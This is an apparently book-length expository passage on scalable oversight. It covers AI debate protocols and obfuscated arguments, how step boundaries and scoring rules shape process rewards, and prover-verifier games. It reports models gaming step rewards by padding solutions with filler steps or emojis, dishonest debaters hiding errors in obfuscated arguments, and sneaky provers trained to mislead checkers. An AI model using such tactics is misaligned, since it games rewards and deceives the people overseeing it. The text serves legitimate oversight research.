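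Much of the reduction in checking comes from letting debaters make broad claims. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model without such claims, where each debater can only reveal one fact at a time. If the question is whether K facts are all true, and they are, the honest debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent can talk about something else. If the debate ends one fact too early, the checker's answer can be maximally wrong. In a recursive debate, the honest debater can claim that all K facts are true and challenge the opponent to name a false one, so the checker needs to look at only one fact.

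Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that a checker with limited time could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, but their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. By convention, Alice makes the claim and Bob challenges it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that the 2018 protocol requires Bob to work out which of Alice's *sub-claims*, the smaller claims she offers in support, is false. This may take far more computing than Alice needed to write them.

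### Knowing that there is an error but not where

You can know that a number has factors without knowing what they are. If p is a prime greater than 2, then 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by p. So if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. Since 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, multiplying by 2¹² doesn't change the remainder. So 2⁹⁰, which is (2¹²)⁷ × 2⁶, leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. Therefore 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

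The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such a number can be much harder. If it is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows an efficient way to factor it on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show how a debate can fail. Let x be a product of two such primes. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. She and Bob can both run the Miller–Rabin test, so they both know she is wrong about at least one interval. But Bob has to say which one. If he picks an interval without a factor, Alice's claim about that interval is true and she wins. If he happens to pick the right one, she divides it into smaller intervals and he has to choose again.

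Bisection can handle an argument of this length. If x has 2,048 binary digits, its smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴. Someone who knew the factor could reach it by halving that range 1,024 times, and the checker would then do a single division. Without knowing the factor, they would have to guess which half to keep each time, and their chance of reaching it would be about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴.

Carol could compare her running totals with Dan's because they were doing the same sum. Bob has nothing to compare, since his reason for thinking that x has factors doesn't involve intervals. This is an *obfuscated argument*, meaning that both sides know it contains an error but neither can feasibly find it.

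### Obfuscated arguments between people

The problem also came up when people took the place of the AI systems. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems in front of checkers who knew less physics. To qualify, a checker had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. With AI debaters, the rules would let the opponent later question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the debate up to that statement answered instead.

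None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and supports each claim by the same method.

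They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose that F is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then picks two more such statements, B and C, and uses them to support her claims. She supports claim 1 with 1.1 and 1.2, and claim 2 with 2.1 and 2.2:

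| Sub-claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| 1.1: If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| 1.2: If 1.1 is true, then A | A is false and B is false |
| 2.1: If C, then claim 2 | A is true and C is true |
| 2.2: If 2.1 is true, then claim 2 | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four sub-claims is false, and each has a 25 per cent chance of being false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 sub-claims and still only one is false. An honest opponent can only say that each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

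Honest arguments can look very similar. Barnes and Christiano show two arguments that each contained about 30 claims, even though the debaters had expanded them less than halfway. At the bottom level, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100 per cent against 96. To side with the honest debater, the checker often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which is hard for someone who doesn't know much physics.

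This leaves the checker without a good rule for judging long arguments. If Bob loses whenever he can't point to an error, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If he can win by saying there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example alone would defeat debate. The honest side might convince the checker that the proof behind a primality test is so simple that someone would have found any mistake in it, while nobody would expect to find a factor by searching. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. But they give examples rather than success rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so we know that people can write such arguments but not how often a good opponent would be stuck.

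They concluded that a checker can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were false. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make Alice write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge, as Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras do in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). Bob goes through the argument by machine and objects to one step, and the person judges only that step. Under this protocol, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win.

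In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Bob can then find an error by reading, as long as he can predict which step a person would reject. The interval trick no longer works, because Alice would have to list more possible factors than any computer could write down.

The person does very little, but the machines have to process the whole argument. After three rounds of splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims, Alice has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, which is manageable. After ten rounds, she would have about 9 × 10¹⁹. The method therefore works for arguments that are too long for people but short enough for computers. However, it gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that nobody has to expand the parts that aren't in dispute.

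### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but give Bob an easier job. In their *prover-estimator debate*, Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she scores points in proportion to his error. In the early rounds, Bob's estimate for a claim is tested against his estimates for its sub-claims, and in the last round it is tested against the checker's judgement.

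Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims and one is false, but neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose one that is true, but Bob's estimate is then only ten percentage points too low, so she gains little. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Bob no longer loses because he can't find the error, as he did in the original debate, and Alice gains almost nothing unless she can find a serious mistake in his probabilities.

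The weakness of this method is that a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true. Bob says that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which. He gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true, so each estimate is off by only one point. But if exactly one sub-claim were false, as he says, her conclusion would certainly be false.

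To be sure of winning, an honest Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, at every split, errors of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. For the argument with 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100. In their example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4.

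If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, she can win by being honest, whatever Bob does. Bob's guarantee is weaker. With computing power comparable to Alice's, he can beat her when she is dishonest, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated, but only on average over the questions used in training. If training works as the theorem requires, Alice should answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but the checker may still favour the wrong debater on a particular question.

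The result also has practical limits. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few sub-claims at a time. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob's strategy, and nobody has those in practice. It shows that a good strategy exists, but training would have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question is how to apply these ideas in real training experiments.

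The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others, while the corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the new version, found and fixed the error.

### Choosing sub-claims at random

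Li, Xun and Chen also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in 2026. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. The debaters have agreed in advance on an *aggregation rule* for deciding whether a claim is true based on which of its sub-claims are true. Bob can object that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on a few of her answers, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and they repeat the process on it. After a fixed number of rounds, the checker judges the sub-claim they have reached.

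Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones these are. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26 per cent, of finding one that she is wrong about.

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one of them, and Bob's chance falls to 2 per cent. Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, an existing measure from the study of algorithms. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more. If correcting some set of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition.

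With 66 supporting papers, it takes at least 17 corrections to reverse the conclusion. We can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If all the sub-claims must be true, correcting any one of them is enough, so each needs a weight of 1:

| Aggregation rule | Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 99 is true | One is true | 1 | 100% |
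| Most of 99 are true | 66 are true | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Most of 99 are true | 50 are true | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 are true | All are true | 99 | at least 1% |

The sensitivity of a majority vote with exactly two thirds in favour approaches 4 as the number of votes grows. The sensitivity is q when all q sub-claims must be true.

To prove that Bob can catch a lie, let ρ be the highest sensitivity the rules allow, and suppose Alice is defending a false claim.

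1. She must be wrong about at least one sub-claim. If all her answers were right, the aggregation rule would give the right conclusion.
2. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse her conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1.
3. The total weight is at most ρ. If Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that she is wrong about.
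4. Alice then has to defend a wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies.

After d rounds with sensitivity ρ, the chance that the checker is looking at a wrong answer, or that Alice has already lost, is at least ρ^(−d). With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 4³ = 64. Running the debate 300 times with fresh random choices reduces the chance of missing the lie every time to below 1 per cent. The checker makes at most 300 judgements, although the full argument may contain 99³ = 970,299 bottom-level claims.

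This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. If Alice's claim is true and she has an argument with low enough sensitivity, she can win every debate by answering honestly. If her claim is false, Bob only has to follow the rules to win. Neither needs to know the other's strategy.

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but not examine how they are made. For an argument with d levels, a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split and a different question at the end of every branch, a checker needs at least 0.8ρ^d judgements to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and Bob helps honestly.

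Suppose the checker asks for m judgements. However it chooses its questions, there is some set of bottom-level answers that would reverse the conclusion if they changed, and the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about none of them, it gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false.

The lower bound counts Bob's judgements as well as the checker's, so it is consistent with bisection, where the honest server has already run every step. The sum-check protocol avoids such limits because the checker can use the algebra of the formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because this would require something like reading the code that produces that judgement.

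### What this means for long deductions

In a chain of deductions, every step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the natural way to split a computation, into the claim that the first half is correct and the claim that the second half is correct. The aggregation rule is "both must be true", which has a sensitivity of 2. It takes log₂ T rounds to reach a single step, so if Bob chooses at random, his chance of reaching the error is

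2^(−log₂ T) = 1/T.

Someone who checks one random step in a chain of a million has a one in a million chance of finding a single error. Repeatedly splitting the chain into ten parts and choosing one at random gives the same chance, 10⁻⁶. Finding the error at random therefore takes about as many judgements as reading the whole chain.

In the example with eight numbers, Carol could guide the checker because she knew the correct running totals. If she had known only that the correct answer was 170, she would have known that Dan was wrong but would have had to guess which addition was wrong. Bisection saves the checker effort only because someone else has already done enough work to find the error.

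Sometimes the prover can avoid the problem with a different argument. To show that a number x is prime, Alice could say that no interval contains a factor, but she might be wrong about only one interval. Or she could say that x passes the Miller–Rabin test for every *base*, the number that the test raises to a power. If x is odd and not prime, Bob has at least a 75 per cent chance of showing that she is wrong by testing one base at random. Alice needs only one argument with low sensitivity, but there may not be one to replace an ordinary chain of deductions.

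### Should a checker distrust fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues think it reasonable for Alice to lose if her argument is too sensitive. They say we should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend their stability requirement in the same way.

This makes sense for evidence. Suppose a scientist cites 99 papers, and a checker is wrong about 1 per cent of papers at random. If the conclusion needs only a majority and two-thirds of the papers support it, that majority will almost certainly survive the checker's errors. If the conclusion requires all 99 papers to be right, the checker has only about a 37 per cent chance of judging every one correctly. A scientist whose argument depends on every paper should look for more evidence.

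But this reasoning is separate from the theorem, which treats every human judgement as correct. In the theorem, sensitivity matters because it makes an error hard to find. This difficulty arises even when the judgements aren't fuzzy, as in a mathematical proof. If the debaters allow a sensitivity of at most 4, Alice loses by splitting a theorem into five lemmas that must all be true, even if she can prove each one. Mathematicians try to check every lemma, and they don't regard a proof as weak because it needs all of them.

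Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Alice to prove a debate's mathematical sub-claims in Lean, so that the debaters argue only about the fuzzy ones. Lean can check a long chain of steps without anyone guessing where an error might be, so sensitivity would no longer matter for that part. They call it an optimistic hope that all the important problems will divide this way.

Some arguments probably won't meet a strict limit on sensitivity. Suppose a program is safe only if 100 functions all work, and people have to judge whether each one does. Alice can support each function with many independent tests, so that a few bad tests don't change the verdict. If two thirds of the tests support each function, the sensitivity is about 4 at the level of tests, but it is still 100 at the level of functions. Bob's chance of catching a false claim is then only about 1 in 400, and the limit would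 make Alice lose before he tried. This protects the checker from accepting an unsafe program, but the checker would also reject a safe one unless Alice could find a different argument.

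## Who decides where one step ends and the next begins

In a debate, Alice splits up her own claim, so she can choose a split that makes her mistake hard to find. Process supervision gives a language model a similar opportunity. A process reward model scores one step at a time, so moving the line breaks in a solution can change its total score. The language model doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever habits score well.

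If the prover had presented the four-line expansion about odd squares as a single step, a reward model would have given all four lines one score, without showing which line was doubtful.

### Four ways to set the boundaries

| Who sets the boundaries | What it costs | How a prover could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The prover marks its own steps | Almost nothing | Put a weak inference in the same step as several sound ones |
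| A fixed rule cuts the text | Little computing, but some cuts fall in bad places | Avoid or add the layout and words that trigger a cut |
| A separate model divides the text | Another model to train and run, with mistakes of its own | Use phrasing that this model fails to split |
| The checker asks for detail where it is unsure | Extra rounds, and a prover who is available to answer | Make a weak step sound so routine that the checker doesn't ask |

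In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a step ended at a line break, and the model placed the line breaks. Lightman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on solutions with one step per line, only to teach it that layout. This took few resources, and training gave the model no incentive to misuse the layout, because they didn't train it on the reward model's scores.

Most later work also cuts reasoning at line breaks or other fixed markers. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this *rigid segmentation* and argue that it often conflicts with the flow of the reasoning. The problem is worst in computer code, where lines depend on each other. If a cut falls after the first line of a loop, the checker has to score a fragment that is not yet right or wrong. Scoring whole functions avoids this but gives much less feedback. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the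 field has no principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends, and that reward models sometimes mark down valid work because of where a cut fell.

A rule can also cut a model's reasoning at words such as "however", "thus", "so", "but" and "wait", which often mark a new step. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such a rule in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*. Their rule skips the opening, where the model usually restates the problem. It moves each cut back to the start of the sentence and requires a minimum distance between cuts. Other researchers had used a second model to divide the reasoning, but Yue and colleagues thought this would add uncertainty.

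Without the minimum distance, those five words would cut the odd-squares expansion before lines 3 and 4, which both contain "so", and leave lines 1 and 2 as one step. That division is reasonable, but replacing "so" with "which means that" would remove both cuts without changing the argument, and a model rewarded for having fewer steps could learn to make that replacement.

### Cutting where the model hesitates

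Some newer methods place step boundaries where the model's next word is uncertain. A common measure is *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several possible words. If two words are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, but if one of them has a probability of 99 per cent, it is about 0.08 bits. A cut at a high-entropy word therefore tends to fall where the reasoning could have gone another way. Zheng and colleagues describe a related method, AdaptiveStep, which adjusts the size of steps to the model's confidence and makes the reward model's judgements more precise.

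These methods don't depend on layout, which helps with code. But they measure where the prover is uncertain, and a checker needs more detail wherever the checker is unsure. Von Neumann might have written a long inference without hesitating, and a student would still have needed it broken into smaller steps. These methods would also place no boundary at a mistake the model made confidently. If training rewarded the model for having fewer boundaries, it could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

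The survey suggests letting models learn to mark their own units of reasoning with a special boundary token, or scoring the same solution at several sizes. In code, for example, one score could cover the syntax of a line and another the logic of a block. Scoring at several sizes seems harder to exploit, since a weak inference hidden in a long step might still show up in the scores for single lines, but each extra size requires another score.

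Steps can arise without anyone marking them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several solutions to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, this amounts to rewarding individual steps. When several solutions begin with the same words, that shared opening acts as a step, and its reward is the average result of the solutions that contain it. If three solutions share an opening and two of them are right, the opening's reward is two thirds.

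A prover can't easily manipulate these boundaries, because they depend on how a whole group of solutions overlaps. But they don't help a reader much, because a step ends wherever the solutions' wording first differs, even in the middle of an inference.

### How the scoring rule changes the incentive

Suppose a checker scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The last step contains a weak inference. To train a model, someone has to turn these scores into a single reward, and each common way of doing this encourages a different kind of rewriting:

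| Version of the solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| With ten trivial steps added, each scored 0.95 | 11.7 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| With the first two steps merged, scored 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| With the last two steps merged, scored 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

If the step scores are summed, the prover benefits from padding the solution with correct statements such as "2 + 2 = 4", because each one adds almost a full point. Averaging the scores rewards padding less, but padding still reduces the weak step's effect on the total score.

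Multiplying the step scores discourages padding, because each added step that scores below 1 lowers the product. The prover can still raise the product by merging steps, but only if the checker scores the merged step too generously, as in the table. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the steps were independent, merging wouldn't change the product. Two steps that are each 90 per cent likely to be right have an 81 per cent chance of both being right, so the merged step would score 0.81.

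The product can also discourage the prover from splitting a step into smaller ones that are easier to check. Suppose the prover replaces a step scored 0.9 with four smaller steps. The product falls unless the new steps score at least 0.974 on average, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.9. If the checker gives each of them 0.95, their product is about 0.81, so the prover could lose reward for making a sound step easier to follow.

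If the solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, padding or merging the first two steps makes no difference. The prover can raise the score only by changing the weakest step. It can improve the inference, which is what we want, or surround it with enough sound reasoning that the checker gives the longer step 0.6. The minimum also reflects only the worst weakness, so a second step scored 0.4 doesn't lower the score of a solution that already has one.

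How much a prover can gain by hiding a weak inference in a long step depends on how the checker scores long steps. A reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels should give a long, dense step a lower score. If a checker instead accepts long steps when it is unsure of them, the prover has an incentive to write more of them.

### Models that padded their solutions

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with a reward for correct final answers plus the sum of its step scores. The number of steps and the length of the solutions both rose sharply, and the model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct final answers.

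One of its solutions was supposed to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were single words or emojis. The reward model gave "ready" 0.12 and "nothing" 0.13, but the solution had so many steps that its total reward was 146.42.

The reward model gave these poor steps low scores, but the scores were still positive, so each step raised the total when the scores were summed. Seven or eight steps at 0.13 add up to about as much as one at 0.93. AI-written Lean proofs also contain many intermediate claims that don't save space, but the proofs at least use those claims.

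Gao and colleagues checked this by adding meaningless or repeated steps to correct solutions. The sum was higher for the padded versions, even with a penalty for length. Dividing the reward by the length didn't fully solve the problem either, because a solution still scored higher than the original when they repeated its last sentence often enough.

They then tried two remedies. One, called *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the three scores in the example become 0, 0 and −0.5. Ten trivial steps scoring 0.95 each would add nothing, so the model can gain only by fixing or removing weak steps. Writing no steps at all would avoid every penalty, but the model would lose the reward for a correct answer.

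The other remedy, *Delta*, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. Adding up these differences cancels the scores in the middle, so the total stays bounded however many steps there are. Both remedies stabilised training across several models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

Yue and colleagues reward differences too, but they measure them without a process reward model. At each cut, they stop the model and have it answer the question several times from that point. If it is right 30 per cent of the time before a step and 70 per cent after it, the step earns a reward of 0.4. A filler step that leaves accuracy unchanged earns no reward, and a step that lowers it gets a penalty. This takes a lot of computing, since every cut needs its own set of answers, and it requires questions with known answers.

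The method still leaves some room for padding. Many useful steps don't change the accuracy immediately, so a step with no immediate effect gets part of the reward for the next large change, if that change comes within a fixed number of steps. A filler step just before an important one would therefore earn some reward. In the reported experiments, training made the solutions much shorter without reducing accuracy, so padding doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

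A simpler fix is to penalize repetition. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit for progress on a calculus problem. Models often exploit such rewards by repeating early steps that earn credit, so the reward is reduced by 0.3 when a solution keeps repeating steps and doesn't reach the right answer. This should work against plain repetition, but probably not against a model that keeps adding new trivial statements.

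### Using the weakest step instead

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute most of these failures to summing the step rewards. They describe a nine-step solution in which the first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. The reward model gave high scores to the planning and correctly gave low scores to the mistakes that followed. Because the rewards were summed, training made planning more likely and attempting a solution less likely, so the model learned to talk about the problem without solving it.

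They replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get zero because they had no effect on the minimum. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, a model trained on step scores did about as well as one trained on final answers, and needed 30 per cent as many training steps. The best model was also trained with a small share of rewards based on the final answer. It solved 82.5 per cent of the problems from a 2023 competition and averaged 53.3 per cent across five benchmarks.

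In practice, they use a smooth version of the minimum. The program multiplies each score r by the weight

e^(−r/T) / (the sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

and adds up the results. The number T, called the temperature, controls how much the lowest score dominates. For the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 gives a total of about 0.41, which is close to the true minimum. Adding ten trivial steps at 0.95 raises it only to 0.43. At a temperature of 1, the total is 0.67, and the same padding raises it to 0.87. The protection against padding therefore depends on keeping the temperature low.

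The minimum didn't stop every kind of exploitation. Cheng and colleagues also saw models shrink their solutions to a single step, or to none. They addressed single-step solutions by changing the baseline, the average against which training compares each attempt, to work at the token level. Some runs collapsed within five updates after the program that checked final answers accepted long, highly repetitive solutions as correct.

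An October 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports the same two patterns in other work. Models trained on step scores often add correct but unnecessary steps, or write extremely few, and their answers don't improve. This is good evidence for padding, but the evidence that models hide weak inferences in long steps is weaker. A one-step solution does hide its reasoning, but the model may simply have left the work out.

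### High scores for wrong answers

Researchers have tested the product of step scores less fully, and its best-documented failure has little to do with merging. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained models on this product without using the final answers. The product rose quickly, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. One wrong solution had at least six neatly numbered steps. The model had apparently learned a style that the reward model scored highly.

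This training hurt the smaller model much more than the larger one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31 per cent of grade-school problems after it, compared with 71 per cent after training on final answers. The 7-billion-parameter model did almost equally well after either kind of training, solving 92.0 and 92.3 per cent respectively.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore use step scores only when every sampled solution to a question is wrong. On all other questions, only the final answer counts. GRPO learns nothing from a question whose sampled solutions are all wrong, because no solution is better than the group's average. This happened for 46 per cent of the training questions with the smaller model, and 83 per cent in a harder collection. Adding this rule to the product brought the smaller model back to 71 per cent on grade-school problems.

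They also compared the scores with those of a second reward model that had played no part in training:

| Training method | Score from the reward model used in training | Score from a different reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The proportion of correct answers was about the same, and very low, but the first method scored much higher with the reward model it had trained on and much lower with the other. Anyone who trains on step scores could easily check results with a second reward model in this way, but the second model can miss the same errors as the first, especially if both were trained on similar data.

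VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the model gains nothing from a change that shifts or scales these totals equally for every solution to a question. The proof doesn't rule out a gain from padding a single solution, because that doesn't affect every solution equally. VeriGate also takes the step boundaries from the model's own output, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that poor boundaries can weaken the method.

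### A case where no division helped

Better boundaries between steps may not be enough. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on two kinds of puzzle. One was to work out the price of a dish from a list of comparisons between other dishes, and the other was to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. About half the puzzles had no answer because the researchers had removed or altered something the deduction needed.

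They tried cutting the reasoning at sentences, at line breaks and at tags that the model wrote around each step. They scored the steps in several ways, including another language model's judgement, measures of entropy, and a rule that compared intermediate values with the correct ones. None of these methods gave models of any size a useful signal on either kind of puzzle. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had also listed process reward models among the approaches that didn't work for them.

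The price puzzles seem close to ideal for step-level feedback. The instructions were to derive exactly one new price in each step, and a program could check the value. If process rewards failed even there, where the steps began and ended was probably not the main problem. The puzzles were very hard for these models. When the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half the puzzles.

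Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts during training did help. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99 per cent of the price puzzles, although the other two solved only 61 and 66 per cent. This suggests that the models needed examples of successful reasoning before feedback on their own attempts could help much. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the failed process rewards, so it is hard to know how close any of them came to working. They do say that each promising design suited only one kind of puzzle, which agrees with the survey's view that steps in mathematics and code need different definitions.

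### Training the prover to be checkable

Another option is to let the prover choose its own steps and reward it when a weaker checker can follow them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They were responding to the fact that ordinary training, which rewarded a model only for correct answers, made its solutions harder to check.

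Their method trains three models in repeated rounds:

1. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A *helpful prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A *sneaky prover* learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky prover's solutions, so it can learn to ignore a layout or confident tone that fooled the last one. The reward models used by Gao, Cheng and Agrawal were not trained against a sneaky prover, so a trick that worked once kept working.

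During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Human checkers with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had been trained on the small verifier's verdicts, not human ones. So a model can learn to write for a weaker reader without anyone defining what counts as a step.

The helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. A developer who can check answers in some other way may not want to accept this loss.

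The same people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training produced one model whose work was easier to check and another that was better at misleading people. This is fine as long as the developer knows which model is which, but a checker who receives a solution from an unknown source can't take its readability as a sign that it is right.

### Limiting the checker's requests

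A checker who can ask for detail also has power over the prover. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and the checker keeps asking for every step to be split into four. After five rounds there are 20,480 steps. An honest prover may have to give up long before that, even though the argument is sound. The checker could be hostile, like the Tortoise, or just too cautious.

One solution is to give the checker a fixed number of requests and let it decide where to use them. This protects the prover, but a dishonest prover can exploit the limit by making many sound steps look doubtful. If one of 20 equally suspicious steps is wrong, a checker with five requests has a 25 per cent chance of asking about it.

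The budget also needs a rule for when it runs out. If the checker then has to accept the argument, a dishonest prover will try to use up the requests. If the checker may reject it, a hostile checker can waste the requests and reject a sound argument. It seems fairer to record which steps the checker accepted and which remain open, at least when nobody needs an immediate verdict.

Deducting points for each request is more flexible. Suppose the checker loses 100 points for accepting a wrong step and 2 points for each request, and a request exposes an error 80 per cent of the time when there is one. If the checker thinks a step has probability p of being wrong, asking saves it 80p points on average, so it should ask when p is above 2.5 per cent. Doubling the 2-point deduction would double this threshold. Refunding the deduction when a request exposes an error would make the checker more willing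 to follow up a real suspicion, while still penalizing frivolous requests.

If the checker's payment for each question goes to the prover, the prover can earn more by leaving steps coarse and waiting for questions. If the prover has to pay as well, it has a reason to write clear steps from the start, but a hostile checker can then run up the prover's costs. A reasonable compromise might be to charge the prover only when its expansion fails.

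Any limit on the number of questions will sometimes stop a checker who was about to find an error. If Katz and Illusie had been allowed only a few questions, they might not have reached the one that exposed the gap in Wiles's proof.

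## Judgements that may not break into smaller ones

A valid deduction can always be expanded into small formal steps, although the expansion may be too long for anyone to read. Other judgements, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks ill or a critic's opinion that a film is dull, may not break into smaller ones at all.

The research organisation Ought uses *factored cognition* to mean breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that this works for hard thinking in general, so people who each know little about the whole problem could solve it together.

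Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer at once. If each copy can hand out 100 tasks of its own, three layers of copies would put in about 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work, though nobody would have thought about anything for more than 15 minutes. It is an open question how much of what one person could do in a century could be done this way.

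Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment, *iterated distillation and amplification*, relies on something similar. People record how they handle small tasks, and a model learns to imitate them and is then used repeatedly to handle larger tasks.

Checking an argument requires less than this. The copies have to find a good way to divide the problem, whereas checking only requires that a prover who already has an argument can write down a suitable division.

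### Does long thinking consist of short thoughts?

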